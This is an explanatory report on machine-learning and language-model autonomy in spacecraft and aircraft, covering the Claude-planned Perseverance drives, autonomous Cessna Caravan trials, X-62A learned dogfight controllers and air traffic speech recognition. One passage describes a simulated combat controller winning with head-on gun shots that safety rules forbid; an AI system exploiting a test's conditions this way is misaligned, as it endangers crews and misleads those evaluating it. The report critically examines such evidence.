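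Researchers are developing similar tools for the people who look after satellites from the ground. In *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era*, Di, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a language-model assistant they built to help engineers find faults in satellite power systems. It located faults with more than 90% precision on data from a replica power system. They left decisions with people because, they argue, responsibility for a spacecraft cannot be transferred to the software.

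### The Mars drives planned with Claude

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave a language model a more direct role in December 2025, when it used Anthropic's Claude to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. A radio signal can take about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer the rover in real time. Human planners normally study the terrain and set waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The rover's navigation software then steers around obstacles between them.

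Claude set the waypoints for the two test drives. According to NASA, the model used images taken from Mars orbit and data on the slope of the ground to identify bedrock, boulders and sand ripples and plan a continuous path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the JPL team first gave the model information from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a route, reviewed and revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

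Before sending the commands for the two plans, JPL ran them through its "digital twin", a simulation of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. The simulation could show whether the commands worked with the rover's software and where the rover was likely to end up, but it could not reveal a hazard missing from the terrain data.

Anthropic reports that the rover's human drivers adjusted the route in a narrow corridor, where ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on both sides. NASA's announcement says that the AI created the route without input from human planners and does not mention the change. The two accounts are compatible if NASA was describing the plan before the drivers changed it.

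Perseverance safely completed drives of 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. According to Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve route-planning time. The drives show that a language model can write a usable plan for a real vehicle on another planet when people have hours to check it, but two successes are too few to establish a low failure rate. Nobody's life depends on the rover's route, though getting stuck can end a mission, as it did for NASA's Spirit after it drove into soft sand in 2009.

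### Learned motion planning on Astrobee

Researchers at Stanford University have tested a learned system inside the space station on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies using fans. The robot has to plan paths through cramped modules full of equipment. It can do this with a conventional optimiser, which starts from a rough guess and improves it step by step until the path meets the limits on speed, turning and distance from obstacles. A poor first guess takes more steps to improve, which is a problem for a small onboard computer.

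The Stanford team trained a neural network on paths the optimiser had already computed, then used the network to give the optimiser a better first guess. In tests aboard the station, this cut the optimiser's steps by about 60% for manoeuvres that involved rotation, and by about 50% for paths around obstacles like those in the training data. The obstacles were virtual, and operators on the ground supervised the runs and could stop them.

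This is a fairly safe way to use a learned system, because the optimiser still has to find a path that satisfies the limits even if the network produces a bad starting point. A bad starting point may waste time or leave the robot without a plan, but it should not by itself send the robot through an obstacle that is included in those limits.

Language models can also help design a controller without running on the spacecraft or operating it. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 run experiments to improve learned controllers for two simulated problems, including docking while avoiding a forbidden zone. The model changed the training settings, read the results and tried again. Jain and Linares then retrained the best docking controller from different random starting points, and it stayed out of the zone every time. A random search over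 the same settings found no workable docking controller. The finished controller is an ordinary learned program that engineers can test before flight.

### ASTREA and the cost of slow answers

ASTREA, which Mousist built at the space company Thales Alenia Space, has come closer to giving a language model control over spacecraft hardware. It managed the temperature of a computer attached to the outside of the space station's Columbus module. The computer had no fan and went through about 45 minutes of sunlight and 45 minutes of darkness on each orbit.

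A learned controller changed the speed of 15 processor cores, or switched them off, to run as much computing as possible without exceeding 57°C. A small language model, Qwen2.5 with about 1.5 billion parameters, received summaries of the controller's performance. It could change only how much the controller tried new actions instead of repeating those that had worked. It had no direct control over the processor cores and no control over the station.

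The language model took between 40 seconds and more than 8 minutes to answer, so Mousist let the controller keep working while it waited for advice. He compared this with the same controller using a standard automatic method to adjust the setting. The table gives average results over 24 hours. A violation is each time a sensor exceeded the temperature limit, which was 60°C on the ground.

| Test | Violations without language model | Violations with language model | Processor use without / with |
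|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, 60-minute summaries | 89 | 51 | 16% / 16% |
| Orbit, 15-minute summaries | 66 | 82 | 40% / 23% |
| Orbit, 90-minute summaries | 66 | 22 | 40% / 48% |

With 15-minute summaries, the language model appeared to make things worse. Mousist attributes this to the advice often being out of date when it arrived. For example, the model might recommend more experimentation after a cool period, and the advice would reach the controller just as the computer moved into sunlight. He then lengthened the summary period to 90 minutes, to match one orbit of the station. Each orbit is much like the one before, so advice based on one was still useful during the next, and violations fell by about two-thirds.

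The results varied a good deal between runs, so the harm in the 15-minute test is less certain than the benefit in the 90-minute one. It is also unclear how much the language model's reasoning contributed, because Mousist's instructions already listed temperature and duration thresholds and, for most of them, the range of settings to choose. A few lines of conventional code could have applied much the same rules in a fraction of a second, but he did not compare the model with such a program.

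Faster processors would shorten the delay, and Mousist expects that chips designed for AI and approved for use in space would also allow larger models. He considers the most powerful language models too demanding for current flight hardware. He concludes that a language model should not intervene in real time unless it can answer much faster than the situation changes. An eight-minute answer is fast enough for a temperature that follows a 90-minute cycle, but too slow for a capsule losing thrusters 260 metres from a space station.

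## Flight trials with a safety pilot or a remote supervisor

Several American companies are testing systems that they hope will operate routine cargo flights with no pilot aboard. Joby Aviation, Reliable Robotics and Merlin have all fitted theirs to the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft often used to carry freight to small airports. The US military is testing controllers trained with machine learning in combat aircraft, including the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. Most of these trials had a safety pilot in the cockpit, and most of the published results come from the developers.

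| Trial | Technology | Aboard | Supervisor | Who spoke on the radio | Amount flown | Interventions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin, Alaska, 2023 | Flight automation with learned speech recognition | Usually two pilots and one or two engineers | The crew aboard | Pilot aboard | 17 flights, 41 landings | Pilots took over two landings; one takeoff failed | Merlin, to the FAA |
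| Joby, Pacific, 2025 | Flight automation with computer vision | Safety pilot | Remote, mainly in Guam | Remote pilot, by design | 43.7 hours | None by the safety pilot during the exercise | Joby and the US Air Force |
| Joby, across the US, 2026 | As above | Safety pilot | Remote | Remote pilot | 3,199 miles | None by the safety pilot | Joby |
| Reliable, California, 2023 | Automatic flight controls | Nobody | Remote | Remote pilot, by design | One flight of 12 minutes | Not published | Reliable |
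| Reliable, New Mexico, 2026 | Automatic flight controls, with radar to avoid traffic | Not stated | Remote | Remote pilot, by design | Not stated | Not published | Reliable and the FAA |
| X-62A, California, 2022–23 | Learned controllers | Safety pilots | Safety pilots | Not published | 21 flights | None in the dogfights | US defence research agency |

### Joby's flights over the Pacific and across America

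Joby acquired its system, Superpilot, in 2024 when it bought part of another company, Xwing. Superpilot can taxi, take off, follow a route and land, and it accepts new flight plans in the air. In July 2025 the converted Caravan flew simulated cargo missions between the Hawaiian islands during a US Air Force exercise, with supervisors thousands of miles away in Guam. *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* (Clouse, 2025) reports that a safety pilot was aboard every flight but never had to touch the controls.

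Joby Aviation advertised more than 7,000 miles of autonomous operations, but *Joby Completes Landmark U.S. Defense Exercise with Autonomous Flight Technology* (2025) shows that only 2,416 of those miles, flown in six sorties over 14 hours, were part of the defense exercise. The other two-thirds came from flying the aircraft across the ocean and back. A long ocean crossing seriously tests the engine and the satellite link, but most of it is holding an altitude and a course, which ordinary autopilots have done for decades.

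In September 2026 the same type of aircraft flew from California to North Carolina. Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026) gives the distance as 3,199 miles and reports "zero control inputs" from the safety pilot. Case's *'First' trans-USA autonomous flight* points out that the aircraft made the journey in stages, stopping in Phoenix, Fort Worth and South Carolina. Remote supervisors worked from California and from an air force base in South Carolina, up to 2,323 miles from the aircraft.

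Some coverage gave the impression that the cockpit was empty. One example is the finanzen.at headline *Joby Just Flew an Aircraft Across the United States With No Pilot* (2026), although the article itself mentions the safety pilot. Paul's *Autonomous airplane completes first cross-country flight* (2026), in Popular Science, had a subheading that said "without a human pilot" above a photo caption that said there was one. According to Szondy's *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed* (2026), the aircraft flew under an experimental certificate, and FAA rules required a safety pilot aboard.

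A second pilot supervised the flight from the ground. Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) explains that this remote pilot is legally in command, updates the flight plan and talks to air traffic control. The figure of zero control inputs covers only the pilot in the cockpit. Joby says the aircraft rerouted around thunderstorms, but not whether the software or the remote pilot noticed the storms and chose the new route. If the remote pilot did, a human made some of the hardest decisions of the trip, and the software carried them out.

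Miles are also a poor measure of how often the system did something difficult. Joby named four destinations on the eastbound trip and gave no total number of landings. If there were only four landings, then even if all of them succeeded, the system's true failure rate could still be as high as 53% per landing, at 95% confidence.

Joby claims a longer record of more than 400 flights and 800 automated flight hours, which could be much more informative, but the company does not say how often a pilot took over. If no pilot ever did, the rule of three would put the takeover rate below about one in 130 flights.

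### Reliable Robotics and the empty cockpit

In November 2023 Reliable Robotics flew a Caravan with nobody aboard for 12 minutes at Hollister, California. A remote pilot supervised from the company's control centre in Mountain View, about 50 miles away. This was a bolder test than a much longer flight with a safety pilot, because nobody could take over from the cockpit if the software or the link failed. But one short flight is very little evidence of how often the system would fail.

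A remote pilot cannot replace a safety pilot in every emergency. Some communication satellites orbit about 22,000 miles up, so a signal relayed through one takes about a quarter of a second to travel between the aircraft and the ground. Seeing a problem and sending a correction requires two such trips, which take nearly half a second, plus the time the pilot needs to notice and react. That is too slow when a gust hits just above the runway, so the aircraft has to handle the gust by itself.

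The link that the remote pilot uses to answer air traffic control can also fail. Reliable's design uses two satellite networks, one in low orbit and one in high orbit, and adds ground-based radio links near busy airports (Oxford, 2026, *Reliable Robotics Pursues FAA Certification for Network-Agnostic UAS Datalink System*). If every link failed at once, the aircraft could still fly, but nobody could send it instructions.

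Reliable Robotics is now part of a federal programme that tests new kinds of aircraft in ordinary airspace. Under the programme, it plans to have its own small airline fly cargo from Albuquerque to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado. Reliable's Caravan flew at Albuquerque's main airport in October 2026, and the company says the aircraft taxied, took off and landed autonomously (Daleo, 2026, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*). According to AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*, the FAA did not say whether a safety pilot was aboard or how long the flight lasted. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether the flight went beyond what the company had done three years earlier.

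The FAA has not yet certified the system. When Reliable Robotics announced $160 million of new investment in April 2026, it said the FAA had accepted its certification plans and its means of compliance, which are the agreed ways of showing that a design meets each rule. The company was still delivering the evidence. This acceptance is progress because applicant and regulator can otherwise argue for years about what the applicant must show about a new kind of system.

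### Merlin's 41 landings in Alaska

The most useful public data come from a smaller, older trial in which Merlin tested its system around Fairbanks, Alaska, in June 2023 under an FAA research contract. Merlin's *Development of non-system specific technology to integrate uncrewed aircraft systems* (2023) gives the number of attempts, the failures and their causes, which the other two companies have not published for their trials.

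The Caravan made 18 flights, one of them flown by hand for comparison. It visited five remote airports, some with gravel runways, the smallest of which was 4,000 feet long and 75 feet wide. A typical crew was two pilots and one or two engineers. Staff on the ground could watch the aircraft's position over a satellite link but could not send it commands.

The pilot taxied to the runway, lined up, switched the system on and released the brakes. The system then took off, flew the planned route and approach, and landed. At touchdown the pilot switched it off and taxied to the parking area. The pilots also replied to air traffic control, although speech software monitored the calls and could act on some of them.

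Merlin counted 40 of 41 takeoffs as normal. The other failed because the crew engaged the system before the navigation unit had finished aligning, so the unit had the wrong heading. The crew left the runway, waited for the heading to settle and tried again successfully.

The system also completed 39 of 41 landings, or 95%. With so few attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval is wide, from 83.5% to 99.4%. That range corresponds to between about one failure in six landings and one in 170. For takeoffs, the interval is 87.1% to 99.9%.

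These calculations treat the landings as independent and alike, which they were not. Fourteen were at Fairbanks, and all of them took place within three weeks in the same aircraft. "Landing" here means only up to touchdown, when the pilot took over, so the trial did not test whether the system could keep a Caravan straight while slowing down on gravel.

Merlin says the crosswinds in both failed landings were outside the system's design limits. Excluding both landings makes the record 39 out of 39 and raises the lower end of the interval from 83.5% to 91%. There is a good case for excluding one of them, because a competent operator would have known from the controller's report that the system shouldn't attempt it. A storm was directly over Fairbanks, the controller reported a crosswind of 23 knots with gusts of 33, and the crew switched the system off during the approach.

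The case for leaving out the other is much weaker. The airport's automatic weather station had reported a crosswind of less than 1 knot. At 10 feet above the ground, the crew decided the aircraft was drifting too far and pointing the wrong way, and the pilot took over. They saw only after landing, from the windsock, that the crosswind was probably about 15 knots. The aircraft had left its operating conditions without any warning, and the crew prevented a bad landing because they could see the drift from the window.

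The safety pilot had very little time to react, because an aircraft approaching at 80 knots on a normal 3-degree path descends about 7 feet a second and at 10 feet is only a second or two from the ground. Satellite phone calls during the trial lagged by one to three seconds, and a supervisor on the ground with a similar delay would have seen the drift too late to help. To fly without a safety pilot, the system would have had to detect the drift and abandon the landing by itself.

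Merlin could fly only under visual flight rules, which meant staying out of cloud. This was a serious restriction on the route to Deadhorse, on Alaska's north coast, because cloud often covered the mountains. The pilots steered around the cloud by giving the system new headings, by voice or on a screen. Once that feature became available, they used it an average of 14 times per flight. They sometimes descended through a gap in the clouds by ordering a series of tight turns. Merlin did not count these instructions as failures, which is reasonable because the system did what the pilots asked, but the pilots were still deciding where it was safe to fly.

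The system handled rain, hail and snow in the trial, and gravel made no noticeable difference to its takeoffs or landings. Several approaches crossed rivers, which could have distorted readings from the radar altimeter that the system uses to time the flare, but the readings were accurate when it needed them. Pilots complained that some landings were long, firm or slightly off the centreline, but never thought one unsafe enough to stop. They also reported a lower workload than in an ordinary Caravan, but the sample was very small and Merlin's own staff ran the study.

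### What a flight without interventions shows

If a safety pilot leaves the controls alone for a whole flight, that is some evidence that the system flew safely. Safety pilots are trained to notice trouble and their own lives are at risk, so they would probably have acted if the aircraft had been about to stall or hit a hill. A long run of such flights would show that the system doesn't make frequent, obvious mistakes.

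But a short run of unaided landings is weak evidence of reliability. A system that needed a pilot to take over as often as Merlin's did, on 2 landings out of 41, would still have an 82% chance of completing four landings in a row without help. A clean trip across the United States with four landings would therefore be the expected result. The same system would have almost no chance of completing 400 landings unaided, so a full count of takeovers from Joby's 400 flights would be much stronger evidence than another well-publicised journey.

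The developer also decides when and where to fly. In Alaska, Merlin's team planned each week around the forecast, changed destinations about three times because of weather, and stopped visiting one airport after gravel hit the propeller. People made all of these decisions, which were sensible for safety but removed some of the most difficult flights from the results. Joby's month-long tour allowed time to wait for better weather, though the company has not said whether it waited.

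Comparisons also depend on what counts as an intervention. A safety pilot grabbing the controls clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a remote pilot sending a new route does, or a pilot aboard telling the system to turn left around a cloud. Merlin's trial would have had well over a hundred interventions if every such instruction counted, but if none counted, a developer could report no interventions on a flight where a person chose every turn. Safety pilots also differ in what they tolerate, so one crew might let a firm, off-centre landing continue while another would take over.

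Companies may also publicise only their successes. If a system had an even chance of completing a tour without a takeover, a company that made three attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one such tour to announce. There is no sign that Joby did this, and it announced the tour on 10 September, before the aircraft had reached the east coast. A crash or an abandoned trip would have been hard to hide, but only the crew and the company would know about a brief touch on the controls. Joby does not appear to have published an equivalent result for the return journey.

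Joby has money at stake in these results. Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat* reports that the company's autonomy contracts with the US Air Force grew from nearly $20 million to nearly $37 million. The air force's account of the Pacific exercise supports the claim that the safety pilot made no manual inputs, so the claim doesn't rest on Joby's word alone. However, the air force office that described the exercise had also funded the trials.

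The rules for testing self-driving cars offer a partial model for better reporting of flight trials. California has for years required companies that test cars with a safety driver to report how often the driver or the software ended automated driving. Companies interpreted the rule differently, so the figures were a poor basis for ranking them, but outsiders could see some of the failures. There appears to be no public equivalent for aircraft. A useful one would include every attempted landing, every takeover, every instruction from a remote pilot, and every flight cancelled because of weather.

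### Learned controllers in a real fighter

The X-62A trials tested controllers trained by machine learning. A Caravan's approach to a runway is regular enough for engineers to write rules for it, but in a dogfight the best move depends on what the opponent does next. DARPA, the US defence research agency, used close combat in its Air Combat Evolution programme to find out whether pilots could trust learned controllers in fast, dangerous flying.

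Developers trained the controllers by reinforcement learning over a very large number of simulated fights. A controller typically gains points for getting behind its opponent and keeping the opponent in its sights, and loses points for being in the opponent's sights or hitting the ground. In August 2020 a controller made by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulated contest.

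The contest favoured the program, which received the opponent's exact position, while a pilot would have to rely on sight or imperfect sensors. The program also took head-on gun shots that training rules forbid in real aircraft because of the risk of collision. A controller that had learned to win this way would have been dangerous to put straight into a crewed jet.

The US Air Force had long used the X-62A to imitate the handling of other aircraft, so the aircraft was already equipped to run untested control software. If the experimental software goes outside set limits, run-time monitors disconnect it and return the aircraft to its ordinary flight controls and the safety pilot.

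Developers tested each controller in simulation before loading it into the aircraft. In the first flights, in December 2022, the controllers fought simulated opponents. DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the simulator, as it had expected. Engineers changed the software, sometimes between flights, and then tested the controllers against a real F-16 flown by a human. These fights began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacking ones, and ended with the two aircraft flying nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

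The X-62A made 21 flights for the programme between December 2022 and September 2023. Safety pilots could switch off the controller at any time, and DARPA reported that none had to do so during the dogfights. That report does not cover disconnections by the automatic monitors. DARPA does not appear to have published how often the monitors disconnected the software, how many dogfights there were, or how often safety pilots took over on the other flights.

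The safety pilots' restraint is also harder to interpret at these speeds. At 1,200 miles per hour, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second, so a pilot who waited until the last moment to see whether the controller would turn away could not have prevented a collision. The safety pilots must have judged earlier that the paths were acceptable. This suggests that the controllers were flying predictably, but it also means that much of the protection came from the rules and monitors set up before the flight.

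Over the 21 flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Such changes normally take far longer to approve, so this was a considerable achievement. But the flights tested many different versions of the software, which makes them hard to treat as one record. Even if all 21 had used the same version and none had needed a takeover, the failure rate could still have been as high as 13% per flight.

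DARPA did not disclose who won the dogfights. In May 2024 the Associated Press reported that some versions of the software were already beating human pilots, but gave no score. Whether the controllers kept to the rules on minimum distance and height matters more for safety than the win rate, because a controller could win every fight by flying closer to its opponent than a human pilot would risk. Also in May 2024, the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, flew in the X-62A while a learned controller handled the combat manoeuvres, with a safety pilot also aboard.

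The controllers handled a short, well-defined part of the job in reserved airspace, so the trials provide little evidence about whether such a controller could run an airline flight.

### Military aircraft with nobody aboard

In July 2023, software trained by machine learning also flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an experimental uncrewed combat jet, for three hours over Florida's coastal test ranges. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, developers had first trained the software over millions of hours of simulation and tried it on the X-62A. The X-62A carried a safety pilot who could take over, so engineers could find mistakes more safely before the software flew an aircraft with no pilot aboard.

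In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested a learned system called Centaur in a Gripen E fighter with a safety pilot aboard. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft for long-range combat and told the pilot when to fire. In the last of the three announced flights, the opponent was another real Gripen. Long-range combat gives a person more time to notice a bad decision than a dogfight does, but the decision may be harder to judge because the opponent is out of sight.

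The US Air Force is developing larger uncrewed jets to accompany its fighters. General Atomics first flew its YFQ-42A in August 2025, and Anduril followed with its YFQ-44A that October. Anduril said its aircraft flew and landed without anyone steering it with a stick and throttle, though an operator supervised from the ground. Conventional automation can take off and follow a route this way, so these first flights are not evidence that the aircraft can fight. The Air Force has chosen separate companies to supply the software for combat missions and says people will decide when to use weapons.

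Merlin has also moved towards military cargo. It and the aircraft manufacturer Textron have presented an autonomous version of the twin-engine SkyCourier, meant to carry about 2,700 kg from rough runways, according to Logupdate Africa's *The Rise of autonomous cargo aircraft*. The autonomous version is still a concept, so it has no flights to compare with the Alaska trial.

The US Army's Black Hawk helicopter has flown with an empty cockpit. In February 2022, one equipped with software from its manufacturer, Sikorsky, flew for about 30 minutes at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, and avoided imaginary buildings along the route. That October, it flew 83 miles in Arizona carrying medical supplies. In a separate flight, an operator on the ground redirected it by radio and tablet while it carried a load on a sling. In 2025, Sikorsky unveiled a cargo version with no cockpit. A helicopter like this can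 hover or land in a field if something is wrong, an option Merlin's Caravan did not have when it drifted off the centreline 10 feet above the runway.

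## Understanding and following spoken instructions

An operator on the ground can send an uncrewed aircraft a new route by data link, as happened with the Black Hawk in Arizona, but air traffic controllers still give most of their instructions by voice. An aircraft with no pilot aboard therefore needs either a person on the ground or software to answer the radio. Garmin's Autoland transmits spoken radio messages but does not process the replies, and Joby and Reliable Robotics have a remote pilot handle the radio. Merlin is trying to build an onboard system that can understand controllers and reply to them.

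Pilots and controllers follow a fixed routine when they speak to each other. *AIRHILT* (2025), a paper on detecting conflicts between aircraft, divides it into four steps. The pilot makes contact, the controller gives an instruction, the pilot reads it back, and the controller listens for mistakes and corrects them before the pilot acts. Software that replaces the pilot has to do several things in this routine that trained pilots do almost without thinking.

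### One call, step by step

During Merlin's trial in Alaska in June 2023, a controller called the aircraft "november three charlie bravo" and, because of other traffic, told it "correction uh turn left left turn heading uh zero niner zero". Controllers shorten the aircraft's registration, N713CB, to its last three characters, and "niner" is the standard way to say nine on the radio. The pilot had to turn left to a heading of 090, which is due east.

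Merlin did not publish the aircraft's heading at the time. The table supposes that it was 200, a little west of south.

| Step | Correct result | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the words | "Zero niner zero" | The software hears "zero five zero", which is 40 degrees off |
| Decide who the call is for | N713CB | The software ignores the call because the controller used the short call sign |
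| Extract the command | Turn left to heading 090 | The software takes it as a turn of 90 degrees to the left, which ends on heading 110 |
| Check it against the aircraft's state | Left is the shorter way round, and the terrain to the east is low enough | The software uses an old position and misses a hill |
| Read it back | "Left heading zero niner zero, three charlie bravo" | The software reads back the right heading but sends a different one to the autopilot |
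| Carry it out | Turn left and hold 090 until the next instruction | The aircraft returns to its planned route too early |

Software has to work out from the meaning of a call how far back the word "correction" reaches. The word normally replaces something the speaker has just said, but in this call only the call sign comes before it. The controller was probably correcting an earlier transmission, and a program that deleted everything before "correction" would no longer know which aircraft the call was for. In another call, a controller said "navajo correction caravan three charlie bravo", which replaced only the type of aircraft.

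Misunderstanding a third correction could be dangerous. A controller at Fairbanks warned the crew about turbulent air behind a departing aircraft, then said "correction uh disregard hold short runway two zero right". The controller wanted the crew to disregard the previous words and stop before the runway. Without punctuation, the words could also mean that the crew should disregard an order to stop, which would send the aircraft on to the runway. The controller ended the call by telling the crew to hold because of the turbulence, which rules out the second reading, but only if the software transcribes that part correctly.

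The read-back protects against many of these mistakes. If the software wrongly transcribes an instruction as "zero five zero" and reads that back, an attentive controller will correct it. But this works only if the software builds the read-back from the command it is about to carry out. A program that repeated its transcript could correctly read back "zero niner zero" while another part of the software set the autopilot to 110, and the controller would have no reason to object.

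### What controllers said on 12 flights

Merlin sorted the radio traffic from 12 of its Alaska flights. Its software detected 4,102 utterances, of which 453 (11%) were meant for the aircraft and 692 came from it. The other 2,957, nearly three-quarters, did not involve the aircraft. An average flight had about 340 utterances, from which the crew had to pick out the 38 meant for them.

Only 37 of the 453 calls, about three per flight, required a new speed, height or course. Another 116 told the pilot to change a setting, such as the radio frequency, the identification code or the air pressure that the altimeter uses to work out height. An error of 0.1 inches of mercury in the pressure setting makes an altimeter read about 100 feet wrong. In one of Merlin's transcripts, the pressure has five digits instead of the usual four, so the software would have had to detect that the number was impossible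 and request a repeat.

In about 15% of the calls, controllers asked for information. Many questions were simple, such as how high the aircraft was or where it would park. Others took judgement to answer. One controller asked whether the pilot would rather slow down by 20 knots or accept a new heading to stay behind another aircraft. Another had noticed the Caravan straying from its course and asked whether it had met ice or turbulence.

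Software would need cameras or other sensors, not just better speech recognition, to handle the 28 calls that required the pilot to look outside. Most of these calls concerned other aircraft. For example, the controller might tell the crew to follow a particular Caravan to the runway, or to stay clear of a C-130 transport by watching it. The software would have to find the right aircraft and tell the controller when it could not.

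Controllers at different times called the aircraft "november", "caravan", "experimental", "cessna" and, by mistake, "navajo", and sometimes left out the call sign. At Galena, a helicopter whose call sign also ended in "charlie bravo" was using the same frequency. A pilot can usually tell from the conversation which aircraft is meant, but a program that requires an exact match would miss some calls, and one that accepts loose matches might follow instructions meant for another aircraft.

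### How small errors add up

If each of the six steps goes right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, all six go right on about 94% of calls (0.99⁶). The chance of a flight with 38 calls and no mistakes is then about 10% (0.94³⁸). The table shows how this chance changes with the reliability of each step.

| Each step goes right | One call handled correctly | All 38 calls in a flight | The three calls that change the flight state |
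|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 10% | 83% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 80% | 98% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 98% | 99.8% |

Controllers would catch some of the mistakes. If they caught nine out of ten, a system that got each step right 99% of the time would still make at least one uncaught mistake on about 20% of flights. Most of these mistakes would probably be harmless, but an airline makes thousands of flights. The trial also took place in a quiet region, where only one of the six airports had a control tower, so a flight into a busy city could involve many more calls.

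Real mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. A noisy radio or an unfamiliar accent can cause mistakes in several calls in a row, so many flights would have none and a few would have a lot. Those few are more worrying, because repeated requests to "say again" take up the controller's time when the radio is already hard to hear.

Merlin gives no accuracy figure for the steps its software performed, so their reliability is unknown. It says the Alaska recordings will help it improve the software, but not how often the pilots had to enter an instruction because the software failed to handle it. The pilots answered the radio throughout, so the trial did not test automatic read-backs to controllers.

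### Recognising the words

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. It treats every word as equally important. In the 17-word heading call from Alaska, leaving out both "uh"s gives an error rate of 12% and does no harm. Transcribing "niner" as "five" sends the aircraft the wrong way, though the error rate is only 6%.

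The word error rate can therefore make a system look worse or better than it is. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) describes a test on 250 real radio calls at an airport without a tower. A general-purpose speech recogniser transcribed the calls, and a language model then identified the speaker and what the pilot intended to do. The language model did both with high accuracy despite fairly high word error rates. However, identifying where a pilot is going tolerates transcription errors better than obeying a controller does, because it rarely depends on a single digit.

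Three recent studies give error rates for recognising English spoken by controllers and pilots in different places. All three used versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. *ATCCaps* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) used real radio recordings. *Structured Command Extraction from Air Traffic Control Communications Using Large Language Models* (Mekerishvili, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used 31 minutes of controllers' speech from Dutch simulator exercises. *ASTRA* (Chew, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training simulator built for Singapore's air force and tested on local controllers' speech.

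| Speech | General-purpose recogniser | Recogniser adapted to aviation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real radio from several airports, with varied accents (ATCO2) | Not tested | 14.9% | Li and colleagues |
| Real radio from Czech airspace (UWB-ATCC) | Not tested | 20.0% | Li and colleagues |
| Simulator exercises for Dutch and neighbouring airspace | 34.8% | 14.6% | Mekerishvili |
| Controllers with Singaporean accents | 78.8% to 107.8% | 14.5% or 23.5% | Chew and colleagues |

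An error rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. The worst result came from a small version of Whisper, but even the large version had an error rate of nearly 80% on the Singaporean recordings. Its error rate on ordinary Singaporean speech was only 24%, so the accent alone cannot explain the failure. The problem seems to have been the combination of local accent, local place names and aviation language.

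Chew and colleagues report their adapted system's error rate as 23.45% in their summary and discussion, but as 14.45% in their table of results. Either figure is a large improvement. Outsiders cannot easily check which is right because the Singaporean test recordings are not public. Chew and colleagues trained the recogniser mostly on synthetic speech, which is an inexpensive way to cover rare place names.

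The result on the ATCO2 recordings may also be too favourable. Li and colleagues tested a ready-made recogniser without training it further. According to *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026), the same developer had trained a smaller version on both ATCO2 and UWB-ATCC. If the larger version they tested was trained on the same material, its training data may have included some of the test recordings.

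Comparing error rates from different studies is risky. Chew and colleagues cite an earlier study in which WhisperATC, another adapted recogniser, had an error rate of 1.19% on a set of clean simulator recordings. When they tested the large version on the same set, they got 22.5%. The studies may have tidied the transcripts differently before scoring them. If one study counts "280" as a match for "two eight zero" and another does not, the same recogniser can have a much lower error rate in the first.

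Good adapted systems still typically appear to have an error rate of about 15% in these tests. If the errors fell at random, only about 6% of 17-word calls would be transcribed without an error. The later steps therefore nearly always have to handle transcripts that contain errors.

### Working out whose call it is and what it asks

The aircraft's call sign is one of the hardest parts of a call to recognise. Li and colleagues tested a separate system for checking whether a given call sign matched a recording. It was right 89% of the time on the ATCO2 recordings and about 76% on the Czech ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

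Even with 89% accuracy, the system would often act on calls meant for other aircraft, because most calls on a shared frequency are for someone else. The published scores imply that it missed about 8% of true matches and accepted about 14% of false ones. On Merlin's 12 flights, a system with those error rates would have correctly accepted about 416 calls and wrongly accepted about 405, so nearly half of the calls it acted on would have been for other aircraft. Li and colleagues offered the system only as a baseline for other researchers to beat, and a practical one could do much better by comparing each call with a list of nearby aircraft.

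Mekerishvili tested the next step, turning a transcript into a structured command. She wanted to help or replace the people who play pilots when controllers train in a simulator. She gave Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, the transcripts of 514 test instructions. For each one, the model had to fill in the call sign, action, number, unit and any conditions.

She scored the results with F1, a measure that has a maximum of 1 and falls when the model misses an item or adds a wrong one. When differently worded answers with the same meaning counted as correct, the model scored 0.95 on transcripts written by a human and 0.86 on those from the adapted recogniser. These scores are for individual items, so if the errors were spread evenly, 0.86 would mean that the model got all four items in a typical instruction right only about 55% of the time. The true share is probably higher because errors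 tend to fall in the same calls.

Poor transcripts affected call signs most. With human transcripts, the language model's F1 score for call signs under stricter scoring was 0.93 in one airspace sector and 0.97 in the other. With the recogniser's output, the scores were 0.76 and 0.71. In one case the recogniser turned "eight one november" into "eight two november", and the language model assigned the climb instruction to an aircraft from a different airline.

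Some mistakes occurred even with a perfect transcript. A controller began a call to KLM 88, said "correction", and changed it to KLM 1188, but the model kept KLM 88. If the model had been flying KLM 1188, it would have missed an order to descend. In another call, the model changed a radio frequency from 123.705 to 123.770, a number nobody had said. It also misspelt OMELO, a point on the route map, all three times it came up.

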